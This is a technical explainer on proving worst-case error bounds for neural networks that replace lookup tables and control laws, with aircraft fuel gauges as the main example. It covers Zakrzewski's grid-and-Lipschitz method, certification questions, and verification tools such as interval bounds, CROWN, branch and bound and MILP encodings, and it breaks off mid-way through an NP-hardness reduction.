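# Certifying Bounded Error in Learned Function Approximators and Controllers

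## What does it mean to certify the error of a learned function?

A learned function approximator is a neural network, or a similar formula with adjustable numbers, used in place of another function such as a lookup table, a physical model or a control law. Engineers use it because it takes less memory than the original or runs faster. Certifying its error means proving that its output differs from the original's by no more than a stated amount for every input in a stated range.

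An aircraft fuel gauge is a typical case. Fuel in a wing tank tilts as the aircraft rolls and pitches, so the gauge has to calculate the quantity from several readings, and manufacturers have traditionally stored the tank's geometry in a lookup table. With 20 grid values per input, a table with three inputs needs 8,000 entries and one with six needs 64 million. Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, held by Simmonds Precision Products, proposes replacing the table with a small neural network and describes how to check the network against the table.

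A steering law is a similar function used for control. It takes a car's sideways offset from the lane centre and its heading error, and returns a wheel angle. Under model predictive control, computing that angle means solving an optimisation problem at every time step, and a network that reproduces the answers avoids most of that computation. In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) fits networks to control laws of this kind.

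### Networks, domains and worst-case error

A feedforward network passes its input x through a series of layers. In the notation of Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, lightly adapted:

h₀ = x,  hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L,  N(x) = aᵀh_L

Training chooses the weight matrices Wₖ, the bias vectors bₖ and the output weights a. The activation σ acts on each component separately. In a ReLU network σ(z) = max(0, z), so each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For any fixed set of units that output zero, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its graph is made of flat facets that meet at creases.

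A radial basis function (RBF) network is a weighted sum of bumps:

N(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ g(‖x − cᵢ‖ / σᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the centre of bump i, σᵢ its width and wᵢ its weight. The usual choice of g is the Gaussian, g(t) = exp(−t²), which makes the surface smooth and curved, with no facets.

Call the function that the network imitates the reference function, f, and the bounded set of inputs that matter the domain, X. The worst-case error is then

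e* = max over x in X of |f(x) − N(x)|

An error bound ε is a number proved to be at least e*, and the certificate is the proof or the mathematical object that encodes it. The bound applies only to a specified domain of inputs. Zakrzewski's lookup table covers a rectangle of inputs, and the table software moves any input outside that rectangle to a nearby point inside it. The network software has to clip its inputs in the same way, or the certificate might not cover what the gauge computes in flight.

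### Average error against worst-case error

Training usually minimises the mean squared error over a set of samples. Suppose a network on [0, 1] matches its reference function exactly, except on an interval of width 0.001 where the error rises linearly to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0. The squared error of a triangular spike with height 1 and base width w integrates to w/3, so the mean squared error here is about 0.0003, while the worst-case error is 1. If the output is the fraction of fuel left, the network could report a full tank when the tank is empty. Narrowing the spike drives the mean squared error towards zero but leaves the worst-case error at 1, so a low mean squared error does not by itself bound the worst-case error.

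Three ReLU units are enough to make such a spike at a point c:

2000 · [max(0, x − c + 0.0005) − 2 max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − 0.0005)]

A test set of 1,000 random points has a 37% chance of missing it altogether.

This also happens in ordinary training, though less dramatically. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy one-dimensional function. The network's average absolute error was 0.0028, and its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

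A limit on the error's steepness rules out narrow spikes. A function g has Lipschitz constant K if |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ K‖x − z‖ for all x and z in the domain. The spike above needs K = 2000. If the error f − N had a Lipschitz constant of 10, a large error would have to spread over a wide stretch of inputs, and a mean squared error of 0.0003 would cap the worst case at roughly 0.2. This cap requires the exact average over the domain, not an estimate from test points. The error's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the constants for f and N, a fact Bemporad uses in one of his proofs. With such a constant, a finite grid of test points can bound the error everywhere.

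### Existence, probability and proof

"This network approximates f to within ε" can stand for three different claims, and people often slide from one to another.

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that an accurate network exists. Mukherjee and Talukdar trace the classical ones to 1989, when Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik and colleagues used three different techniques to reach much the same result. A network with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units (units whose output climbs from 0 to 1) can come within any ε > 0 of any continuous function, everywhere on a closed and bounded domain. In 1993 Leshno and colleagues showed that a continuous activation, such as ReLU, suffices if and only if it is not a polynomial. For radial basis function (RBF) networks, the best-known theorem is Park and Sandberg's, also from 1993, which covers the Gaussian. *On the universal approximation property of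 radial basis function neural networks* (Ismayilova and Ismayilov, 2023) shows that if a designer restricts the centres to a fixed finite list, then on any domain with an interior in two or more dimensions, there are continuous functions that the network cannot approximate to arbitrary accuracy, however many units share those centres.

These theorems concern worst-case error, as a guarantee would, but Cybenko's proof doesn't provide the network's weights. He argued by contradiction. If networks could not get close to some continuous function, there would be a nonzero signed measure (a way of assigning positive and negative weight to regions of the domain) against which every possible neuron integrates to zero. But making a neuron steeper and steeper turns it into a step function, and if all the step functions integrate to zero, the measure must be zero as well.

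Even a constructive proof certifies only the network it constructs. For a reference function f on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant K, Mukherjee and Talukdar construct a network whose output is a staircase with K/ε steps, rounded up. The staircase matches f at evenly spaced points and stays within ε of f everywhere. With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, this takes 200 units. The proof does not bound the error of a network of the same size trained by gradient descent.

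Berner and colleagues studied target functions that are ReLU networks, so a perfect approximator exists by assumption. They proved that any algorithm able to recover every such function to a given worst-case accuracy from point samples needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension and the depth. For 15 inputs, seven layers, coefficients up to 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If accuracy is measured by average squared error instead, a number of samples polynomial in the input dimension is enough. The result applies to a learner that knows only the target's architecture and the limits on its weights. Checking one trained network with known weights against a reference function that can be analyzed is a different and often much easier problem.

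The statistical claim is that this particular network's error is probably small. An engineer draws inputs at random, measures the error at each, and concludes with a stated confidence that the error exceeds ε on only a small share of inputs. If n independent draws show no violation, that share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zakrzewski's later patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, uses confidence intervals to reduce the number of samples needed for such a check. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to attach an interval to each prediction, typically gives the same type of claim.

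The statistical claim has two weaknesses in safety work. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* that it no longer holds if the engineer samples from a slightly wrong distribution. They also cite the argument that demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours, which is close to aviation requirements, takes at least a billion hours of testing.

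Sidrane and colleagues compared sampling with proof on a fuel gauge, a network that estimates fuel mass from noisy readings of nine pressures and three components of acceleration. The network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 units. They recorded the largest error among 63,000 random samples in each fuel-mass bin, then computed a verified upper bound, which was about 15% in the worst cases and far above the sampled maximum. To check whether the bound was too cautious, they ran the worst inputs the optimiser had found through the original tank model and the network. The resulting errors nearly matched the bound, which showed that random sampling had missed real errors. This is unsurprising with four state variables and 12 sources of noise.

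Certifying the error of a learned function N means proving that |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*. They search X for a counterexample, an x whose error exceeds ε, and the bound holds if an exhaustive search rules out every such x. The largest error found by testing is a lower bound on e*, the maximum error over X, and a certified ε is an upper bound.

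A certified bound can still involve probability if its domain covers only part of a noise distribution. Sidrane and colleagues limit each noise term to within three standard deviations of its mean, which for 12 independent terms covers 96.81% of the distribution. Their bound holds for every value in that range, but they claim nothing about the rest.

### Sound and complete methods

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual definitions. A verification method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Suppose a gauge's worst-case error is 4.8 kg and the requirement is at most 5 kg. A sound but incomplete method might prove only a bound of 7 kg, which leaves the requirement undecided. An unsound method might report a false bound of 4 kg, which someone would then rely on in flight.

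Branch and bound, which splits a problem into pieces until each one is easy, can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) proves this using the fact that each unit is either on or off, so once the method has split on every unit, only finitely many subproblems remain, all of them linear. There can still be too many to check. The fuel gauge network above has 108 hidden units and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁸ on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10³². Practical methods depend on skipping most of them.

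Software can also be unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and some of the counterexamples are hard for standard attacks to find. A tool that claims to prove one of these properties most likely has a bug.

### When the function steers something

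A controller, such as the steering law, is a function that maps the measured state of a system to a command. When the steering law is connected to the car, the two form a closed loop in which the wheel angle changes the car's position and the new position determines the next wheel angle. In discrete time the state follows xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, N(xₖ)), where F describes the car.

An error bound ε on the steering network applies to a single evaluation of the function. If ε is half a degree of wheel angle, an uncorrected error of that size moves a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase, travelling at 20 metres per second, about 0.65 metres sideways in the first second. Feedback would normally correct this, since the growing offset changes the steering command. Whether it does so from every starting state depends on the car as well as on ε, so stability needs a separate proof.

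The error bound is still useful in that proof. Mathiesen and colleagues work with networks that imitate a system's dynamics and treat the error as a disturbance d with |d| ≤ ε in every component. As long as the state stays in the domain, every trajectory of the true system is then also a trajectory of the network plus some such disturbance. A safety property that holds for all of these disturbed trajectories therefore holds for the true system.

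### Four kinds of reference function

The kind of proof available depends on what f is. The hardest case is a process that engineers know only from data. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis supported by the classification society Lloyd's Register, Fischer (1997) observed that a network built from data has no rigorous specification, so the usual methods of software assessment no longer cover everything that matters for safety. The underlying process could do anything between two measurements, so any worst-case bound has to rest on an assumption about it, such as a Lipschitz constant.

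Sometimes the reference function is another network, as when Mathiesen and colleagues compress a large network into a small one. The specification is then complete, because the weights of both networks are known. If both are ReLU networks, their difference is also piecewise linear.

If a function f is defined by a formula, such as a physical law or an explicit control law, we can evaluate it at any input and often bound how fast it changes or curves between the inputs we evaluate. Bemporad's method requires evaluating f wherever the error looks largest.

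A lookup table, together with its interpolation rule, also defines f at every point of the domain, and within each cell the gradient follows exactly from the stored values. Zakrzewski therefore answers the worry about missing specifications by treating the table as the specification, and argues that a network provably close to a valid table is also valid. He adds that when the reference is a simulation of the tank, the bounds hold relative to that simulation. The same limit applies to Sidrane and colleagues, whose tank model combines formulas for pressure with tables of fuel height calculated from a computer-aided design model of the tank. They treat those tables as ground truth, so if the real tank differs from the design model, the gauge can be wrong by more than ε even though the certificate is correct.

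## How can finitely many test points bound the error everywhere?

However many test points an engineer checks, the error could still spike between them. In a patent he filed in 1999 for aircraft software, Zakrzewski rules out such spikes with Lipschitz constants for the network and the table.

His method does not depend on how the network was trained. Training may be unpredictable, but once it ends, the weights are fixed and the network is a deterministic formula. He excludes networks that keep learning in flight, because their output for the same input can change.

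### From the corners of a cell to its interior

The method cuts each axis of a rectangular domain into equal intervals, which divides the domain into boxes, or cells. With two inputs, four intervals along one axis and three along the other make 12 cells with 20 distinct corners. A program evaluates the table f and the network N at every corner and records the error e = N − f.

For a function of one input, suppose the error has Lipschitz constant K and equals e₁ at the left end of an interval of width h and e₂ at the right end. The graph of the error must stay inside a cone that opens rightwards from its left endpoint, with edges of slope K and −K, and inside a similar cone that opens leftwards from its right endpoint. The error on the interval therefore can't exceed the highest point where the cones overlap, which is (e₁ + e₂)/2 + Kh/2.

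With n inputs a cell has 2ⁿ corners, and each corner v gives an inequality |e(x) − e(v)| ≤ K‖x − v‖ for every x in the cell. Averaging all of them gives the first-order bound:

ē − KD ≤ e(x) ≤ ē + KD

Here ē is the mean error over the corners, and D is the largest mean distance from a point in the cell to its corners. That mean distance is greatest at a corner, so D is easy to calculate from the side lengths. The largest upper bound and the smallest lower bound over all cells hold for the whole domain. If they are too far apart, the engineer makes the grid finer and runs the program again.

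For the error, K is the sum of the network's constant and the table's constant. Zakrzewski also applies the formula to the network's output alone, to prove that the output stays within a range that other flight software can rely on.

Averaging over the corners is simple, but the largest corner error plus K times the distance to the nearest corner can give a smaller bound. In a four-dimensional cell with sides h, D is about 1.34h, while no point is farther than h from its nearest corner.

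### Lipschitz constants from the weights

Zakrzewski works mainly with networks that have one hidden layer, N(x) = b₀ + Σₖ aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ). If x moves by a distance d, the input to unit k changes by at most ‖wₖ‖d. The unit's output then changes by at most s₁‖wₖ‖d, where s₁ is the greatest slope of the activation: 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and ¼ for the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Adding up the units gives a constant for the network:

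K_N = s₁ Σₖ |aₖ| ‖wₖ‖

Another formula multiplies s₁ by the length of the output-weight vector and the norm of the hidden weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Computing this norm exactly requires an eigenvalue routine, which Zakrzewski suspects would itself need certifying. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is a safe substitute that requires only elementary arithmetic, but it can overstate the norm by a factor of √p in a network with p hidden units. He recommends computing every variant and keeping the smallest.

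All of these formulas can overestimate the constant. For two hyperbolic-tangent units with input weights (3, 4) and (0, 1) and output weights 0.5 and −2, the sum over units gives 0.5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 4.5, and the version with squared weights gives about 10.5. The true constant is 2.5. The sum adds the units' greatest slopes as if they occurred at the same point and in the same direction, but here the units' contributions partly cancel.

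Computing the constants for one cell at a time reduces the waste. Within a small cell, most units stay away from the steepest part of their activation, so the program can replace s₁ with a smaller number for each of those units, but it has to recompute the constants for every cell.

The table's slopes are easier to bound because it interpolates linearly along each axis between entries. The difference between two neighbouring entries, divided by their spacing, is the exact slope along that edge of the cell. Inside the cell, the slope along each axis is no steeper than the steepest edge parallel to that axis.

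### Using the gradients as well

The first-order bound assumes the error might climb at its maximum rate from every corner. In practice, a well-trained network has nearly the same slope as the table, and the program can check this at the corners. Zakrzewski's second-order bound uses the result of that check.

Draw a line of length r from a corner v to a point x in the cell. The error starts at e(v) and initially changes at some rate g along the line. If K′ is a Lipschitz constant for the error's gradient, the rate can change by at most K′r by the end, so e(x) ≤ e(v) + gr + ½K′r². Averaging over the corners gives:

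ē + G_min D − ½(K′_N + K′_f)D₂ ≤ e(x) ≤ ē + G_max D + ½(K′_N + K′_f)D₂

G_max and G_min are the largest and smallest rates at which the error changes when moving from any corner into the cell, computed from the difference between the network's gradient and the table's. D₂ is half the sum of the squared side lengths. For the network, the gradient's constant again comes from the weights, but s₁ is replaced by s₂, the largest second derivative of the activation, which is about 0.77 for the hyperbolic tangent and 0.096 for the logistic function. One version of the constant is s₂ times the length of the output-weight vector times the square of the hidden matrix's norm. For the table, the constant comes from differences between neighbouring slopes.

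Suppose a one-dimensional cell has width 0.01 and an error of 0.004 at both ends. With K = 5, the first-order bound is 0.004 + 0.025 = 0.029. If the error increases at a rate of 0.1 moving inward from each end, and the gradient constants add up to 50, the second-order bound is 0.004 + 0.0005 + 0.00125 = 0.00575, about a fifth as large.

This bound requires every checking cell to lie inside a single table cell, because the table's slope jumps at the borders between its cells. It also requires the network's gradient to change continuously, which rules out ReLU networks, whose slope jumps at every crease. The first-order bound still applies to ReLU networks, with s₁ = 1.

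### How many cells the proof needs

Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1, the error at every cell corner is at most 0.004, and the worst-case error must be at most 0.01. The error may then grow by at most 0.006 between corners. Suppose also that the error's combined Lipschitz constant is 5 in the maximum norm, which defines the distance between two points as their largest difference in any one coordinate. Every point of a cell with spacing h is within h/2 of a corner in this norm, so the requirement is met if 5h/2 ≤ 0.006, or h ≤ 0.0024. Covering the input range at that spacing takes 417 cells in one dimension and 417⁴, or about 3.0 × 10¹⁰, in four.

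The required spacing depends on the norm. Zakrzewski's constants use Euclidean distance, and a Euclidean constant of 5 in four dimensions would reduce the spacing to 0.0012 and produce about 16 times as many cells.

Bounding the network's second derivatives greatly reduces the count. This calculation replaces the patent's formula with a textbook interpolation estimate, which needs no gradients at the corners. Inside an aligned cell, the table equals the axis-by-axis linear interpolation of its corner values. Interpolating the corner errors in the same way gives a function that never exceeds 0.004, and the true error differs from that function only by the difference between the network and its own interpolation. If the network's second derivative along each axis is at most 50, that difference is at most 50h²/8 per axis. In four dimensions the condition becomes 0.004 + 25h² ≤ 0.01, which 65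 cells per axis satisfy, for a total of about 1.8 × 10⁷ cells.

| Inputs | Cells with a Lipschitz constant of 5 | Cells with second derivatives of at most 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 417 | 33 |
| 2 | 173,889 | 2,116 |
| 3 | 7.3 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁵ |
| 4 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

At a million cells per second, the four-input check takes over eight hours with the Lipschitz constant and 18 seconds with the second derivatives. With six inputs, it takes about 167 years with the Lipschitz constant and three days with the second derivatives. Aligning the checking cells with the table's grid can increase the number of cells a little. A table with 20 grid values per input has 19 intervals, so the number of checking cells per axis must be a multiple of 19. The smallest sufficient multiple is 76, which gives 3.3 × 10⁷ cells in four dimensions.

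The cell count also depends strongly on how accurate the network and the constants are. If the corner errors reached 0.009 instead of 0.004, only 0.001 would be left for growth between corners, and the first-order check in four dimensions would need about 1,300 times as many cells. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 1.8, as in the two-unit network above, multiplies the count by about ten. Splitting only the cells whose bounds are too loose, instead of using a uniform grid, saves much of this work.

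Zakrzewski (2004) wrote that the computation required by the deterministic method grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which limits the method to low-dimensional problems. He proposed random sampling as an alternative. The computation this requires does not depend on the number of inputs, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

### An estimator fed by noisy sensors

A fuel gauge often cannot directly measure the variables that index a table, so the network has to estimate the fuel mass from pressure, temperature and ultrasonic sensor readings. This causes two problems for the method. The readings depend on one another, so their possible combinations do not fill a rectangle, and a given set of noisy readings has no single correct fuel mass to compare the network's estimate with.

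Zakrzewski gets round both by building the grid over the physical state of the tank. In his example the state consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These can vary independently, so their domain is a rectangle. A simulation model supplies two functions of the state x: the true fuel mass f(x) and the ideal sensor readings ψ(x). With sensor noise ζ, the error splits into two parts:

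|N(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(x)| ≤ |N(ψ(x)) − f(x)| + K_N‖ζ‖

The first part on the right contains no noise. It compares two known functions on a rectangle, so the corner method applies once the program has constants for the composite function N(ψ(x)). This function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_N K_ψ, and its gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_N K′_ψ + K′_N K_ψ². The grid has one dimension per state variable, however many sensors there are, so a gauge with 12 sensors and five state variables needs a five-dimensional grid.

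Refining the grid does not reduce the noise term, so the error bound cannot fall below it. Suppose 12 readings, scaled to run from 0 to 1, can each be wrong by 0.01. The noise vector then has a length of up to 0.035, which adds 0.17 to the error bound of a network with K_N = 5. If the output is the fraction of fuel left, that is 17% of a full tank. The noise may add less error than this, since K_N can be an overestimate and the calculation assumes that every sensor errs by the maximum amount in the most damaging combination.

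As before, the bound holds only relative to the simulation model. If the model predicts the sensor readings imperfectly, Zakrzewski suggests widening the noise limits until they cover the discrepancy, and he accepts that the model and the physical sensors may also need certification. Wider noise limits do not cover an error in f, the model's fuel mass.

### Is the network as certifiable as the table?

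Zakrzewski claims more broadly that a regulator who can certify a lookup table can also certify the network that replaces it. Both do simple arithmetic on stored numbers. Apart from storage and speed, the only substantial difference he sees is that an interpolated value never leaves the range of the surrounding entries, so an inspector can read the limits of a table's output from its contents. An inspector can't read a network's output limits so directly from its weights, but Zakrzewski's procedure calculates those limits, which in his view removes the difference.

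For accuracy, this is nearly right, but the errors add up. If the table is within 0.5% of the true fuel mass and the network is within 1% of the table, the network is only guaranteed to be within 1.5% of the true fuel mass. If the table barely meets its accuracy requirement, there is no margin left for the error the network adds.

A small error also does not preserve every property of the table. If a table's entries rise along an axis, its output rises along that axis too, but a network within ε of the table can dip by as much as 2ε on the way up. (Zakrzewski goes too far when he writes that a table is monotonic along every straight line within a cell. With corner values 0, 0, 0 and 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0 along one diagonal. His error bounds do not depend on this claim.)

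The difference matters most when software acts on a comparison between outputs. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres, began as a giant lookup table (Wong, 2022, *Verification*). Owen and co-authors compressed a table from the same family of systems into neural networks, which they trained to rank the possible advisories correctly as well as to produce accurate values. If the table scores two advisories at 0.50 and 0.49, a network within 0.01 of both scores could still rank them in the wrong order. An error bound of ε guarantees the correct ranking only where the table's scores differ by more than 2ε.

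Certification also covers how engineers developed the software. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, report on an industry project whose members included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Airbus, Boeing and Zakrzewski. According to them, current assurance processes require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the design, such as the source code. The table specifies the behaviour explicitly, but traceability is harder because a single weight in a network does not correspond to any requirement, whereas an engineer can trace a table entry back to the calculation of fuel volume at one attitude.

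Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study that is not FAA policy, write that safety assurance in general requires engineers to be able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. A fixed network with a proved bound fits that principle well. They focus, however, on systems that change their behaviour in use, which Zakrzewski excludes.

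European guidance conflicts more directly with his claim that verification can ignore training. Avionics News (2023) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in December 2021 with objectives for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the training process was sound. For a small network checked against a complete table, this evidence adds little to the accuracy claim, because the bound holds however the network was trained. It matters more where no table exists and the training data are the only description of the task. The analogy with a table is therefore a good argument about accuracy, but the rest of certification is still needed.

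Zakrzewski also assumes exact arithmetic. He expects rounding error to be minor, since the calculations are mostly additions, subtractions and multiplications, but a certificate for flight software would still have to bound it.

### Polynomial networks and the FAA tool

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the method to polynomial networks, which combine polynomials in several layers. Their networks also replaced lookup tables, but in flight control. They again used Lipschitz constants to bound the output and the error for every possible input.

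Unlike a network with hyperbolic tangent activations, a polynomial network generally has no Lipschitz constant valid for all inputs, because the slope of a polynomial such as z² is 2z, which grows without limit. It does have one on a bounded domain. For example, if z stays between −3 and 3, the slope of z² is at most 6 in absolute value. In a network with several layers, one way to find the constant is to bound the range of each layer's inputs before bounding that layer's slope. Polynomial activations have since come back into use. In *DeepBern-Nets*, Khedr and Shoukry replace ReLU with Bernstein polynomials to make networks easier to certify.

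Hull and colleagues wrote that their methods were the basis of a software tool that the FAA was qualifying for use on flight-control networks. Qualification would have let developers rely on the tool's results without repeating the checks by other means, but it would not have approved any particular network.

It is unclear whether the FAA completed the qualification. Eighteen years later, Redman and colleagues still found little research on the safety assurance of machine learning. This suggests the tool had not become a standard route to certification, but it is not evidence that the FAA rejected it.

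## How do verification tools bound the output of a neural network?

The corner method often needs a very fine grid. Verification tools instead bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs, working layer by layer, and divide the region only where the bound is too loose.

These tools can also bound the error of a network N. If the reference function f is also a ReLU network, or any other function that a network can reproduce exactly, then the difference N − f is a network, and a bound on the size of its output is an error bound for N.

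A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods differ:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x in [−1, 1]

It computes |x|, so its true range is [0, 1].

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation does the network's arithmetic on intervals instead of numbers. To add two intervals, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends. To multiply an interval by a weight, it multiplies both ends and swaps them if the weight is negative. For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU or the logistic function, it applies the activation to each end. *Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha, 2020) sets out these rules and the theorem that they are sound, meaning that the final interval contains every output the network can produce from the given box of inputs.

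In the example, x and −x both range over [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. An output of 2 would need x to be both 1 and −1. The method can't rule this out, because it records the range of each unit but not how the units depend on x.

The calculation takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. Its bounds are exact if each input enters only once. For example, suppose a single logistic unit has input x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1]. The sum lies in [0.3, 1.5], so the output lies in [0.57, 0.82], and the unit reaches both ends of that range. In a network with several layers, each input reaches the output along many paths, and the bounds usually get looser from layer to layer.

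### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the standard version, known as CROWN or DeepPoly.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. Either way it is linear over the whole region and needs no approximation. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the method encloses it as follows:

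αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

Both units of the example have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives N(x) ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The lower lines give N(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x. If the slopes are equal, the lower bound is 0, the true minimum, but if α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, it is x, which can be as low as −1.

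The choice of slope therefore affects how tight the bound is. Plain CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb, while α-CROWN searches for better slopes by gradient descent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts with a forward pass of interval arithmetic, which gives the bounds l and u for every unit and identifies the unstable ones. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for units with positive coefficients and the lower line for units with negative ones. At the input layer only a linear function of x remains, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of a box maximizes it. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, also runs backward passes from intermediate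 layers to narrow l and u before the final pass, which leaves fewer unstable units and tighter lines.

The same approach also helps compare outputs. If one advisory's score is y₁ = x and another's is y₂ = x + 0.1 for x in [0, 1], their ranges overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is higher. Luna adds the comparison to the network as a final linear layer and bounds the difference y₂ − y₁ directly. In this example, the difference is always 0.1.

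Linear bounds are not always exact, however. A wider version of the spike that test points can miss is:

S(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1]

The network's true output range is [0, 0.5]. Interval bounds give [−2, 2], and linear bounds with the best possible slopes give [−0.5, 1]. All three units are unstable, and no single set of lines fits them well on both sides of the peak.

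### Branch and bound

Splitting the domain at 0 solves the problem for both networks. On [0, 1] the second unit of N is always off, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + 0 = [0, 1]. The left half gives the same range, so even interval arithmetic is now exact. For the spike, the linear bounds on each half are exactly [0, 0.5].

Branch and bound automates this. The tool computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound proves the required property, the region is finished. Otherwise, the tool looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. Smaller parts have fewer unstable units, and the remaining ones have a narrower range, so the bounds improve. Once every part is finished, the property is proved for the whole domain.

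A tool can split on inputs or on ReLU units. Cutting an input's range in half produces smaller boxes. Unlike grid cells, these boxes are small only where necessary, but their number can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting on a ReLU unit creates one branch in which the unit is on and one in which it is off. This can make the method complete for ReLU networks, but the number of branches can double with every unstable unit.

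Splitting on a unit also adds a constraint such as w·x + b ≥ 0, which generally cuts diagonally across the box of inputs. The β-CROWN method includes these constraints in the backward pass, so the tool can keep using fast linear bounds instead of calling a slower solver for each branch.

Splitting on inputs usually suits a control network with four inputs and hundreds of hidden units, while an image classifier with thousands of inputs calls for splitting on units. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, roughly follows this rule, according to its team's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

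Results from that competition show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, uses linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold on networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds on the same library of linear bounds but adds branch and bound, and it proved all 139.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU network can also be written as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable unit with input z and output y, the encoding adds a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

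y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver then maximises the network's output over all inputs and all on-off choices.

The example has two such variables, which give four combinations. If only the first unit is on, the constraints require x ≥ 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the constraints require x ≤ 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If both are on or both are off, x and the output are 0. The maximum is therefore exactly 1.

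Solvers avoid trying every combination by first letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper constraints then limit y to at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. The solver can use both lower constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, whereas CROWN can use only one lower line. Given the same l and u, this relaxation gives bounds at least as tight as CROWN's, but each bound takes longer to compute. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and takes l and u from α-CROWN.

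Satisfiability solvers search for an input that violates the property, for example one with N(x) ≥ 1.1. The solver treats each unit's state as a true-or-false variable, tries values for some of them, and checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. If the solver turns both units of the example on, x has to be 0, so the output can't reach 1.1. The solver records that this combination fails and never tries it again. In a large network, one recorded conflict between a few units can rule out a huge number of combinations that include it. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines this technique with bounds on the network's layers.

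### What NP-hardness means for small networks

Katz and colleagues, who introduced the Reluplex solver in 2017, proved that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that solutions can be checked quickly, and that a fast algorithm for the problem would give a fast algorithm for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

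The hardness comes from the ability of ReLU units to do logic. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1. For this clause, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, as long as the inputs are whole numbers. Two outputs complete the network:

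y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause units)
y₂ = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)]

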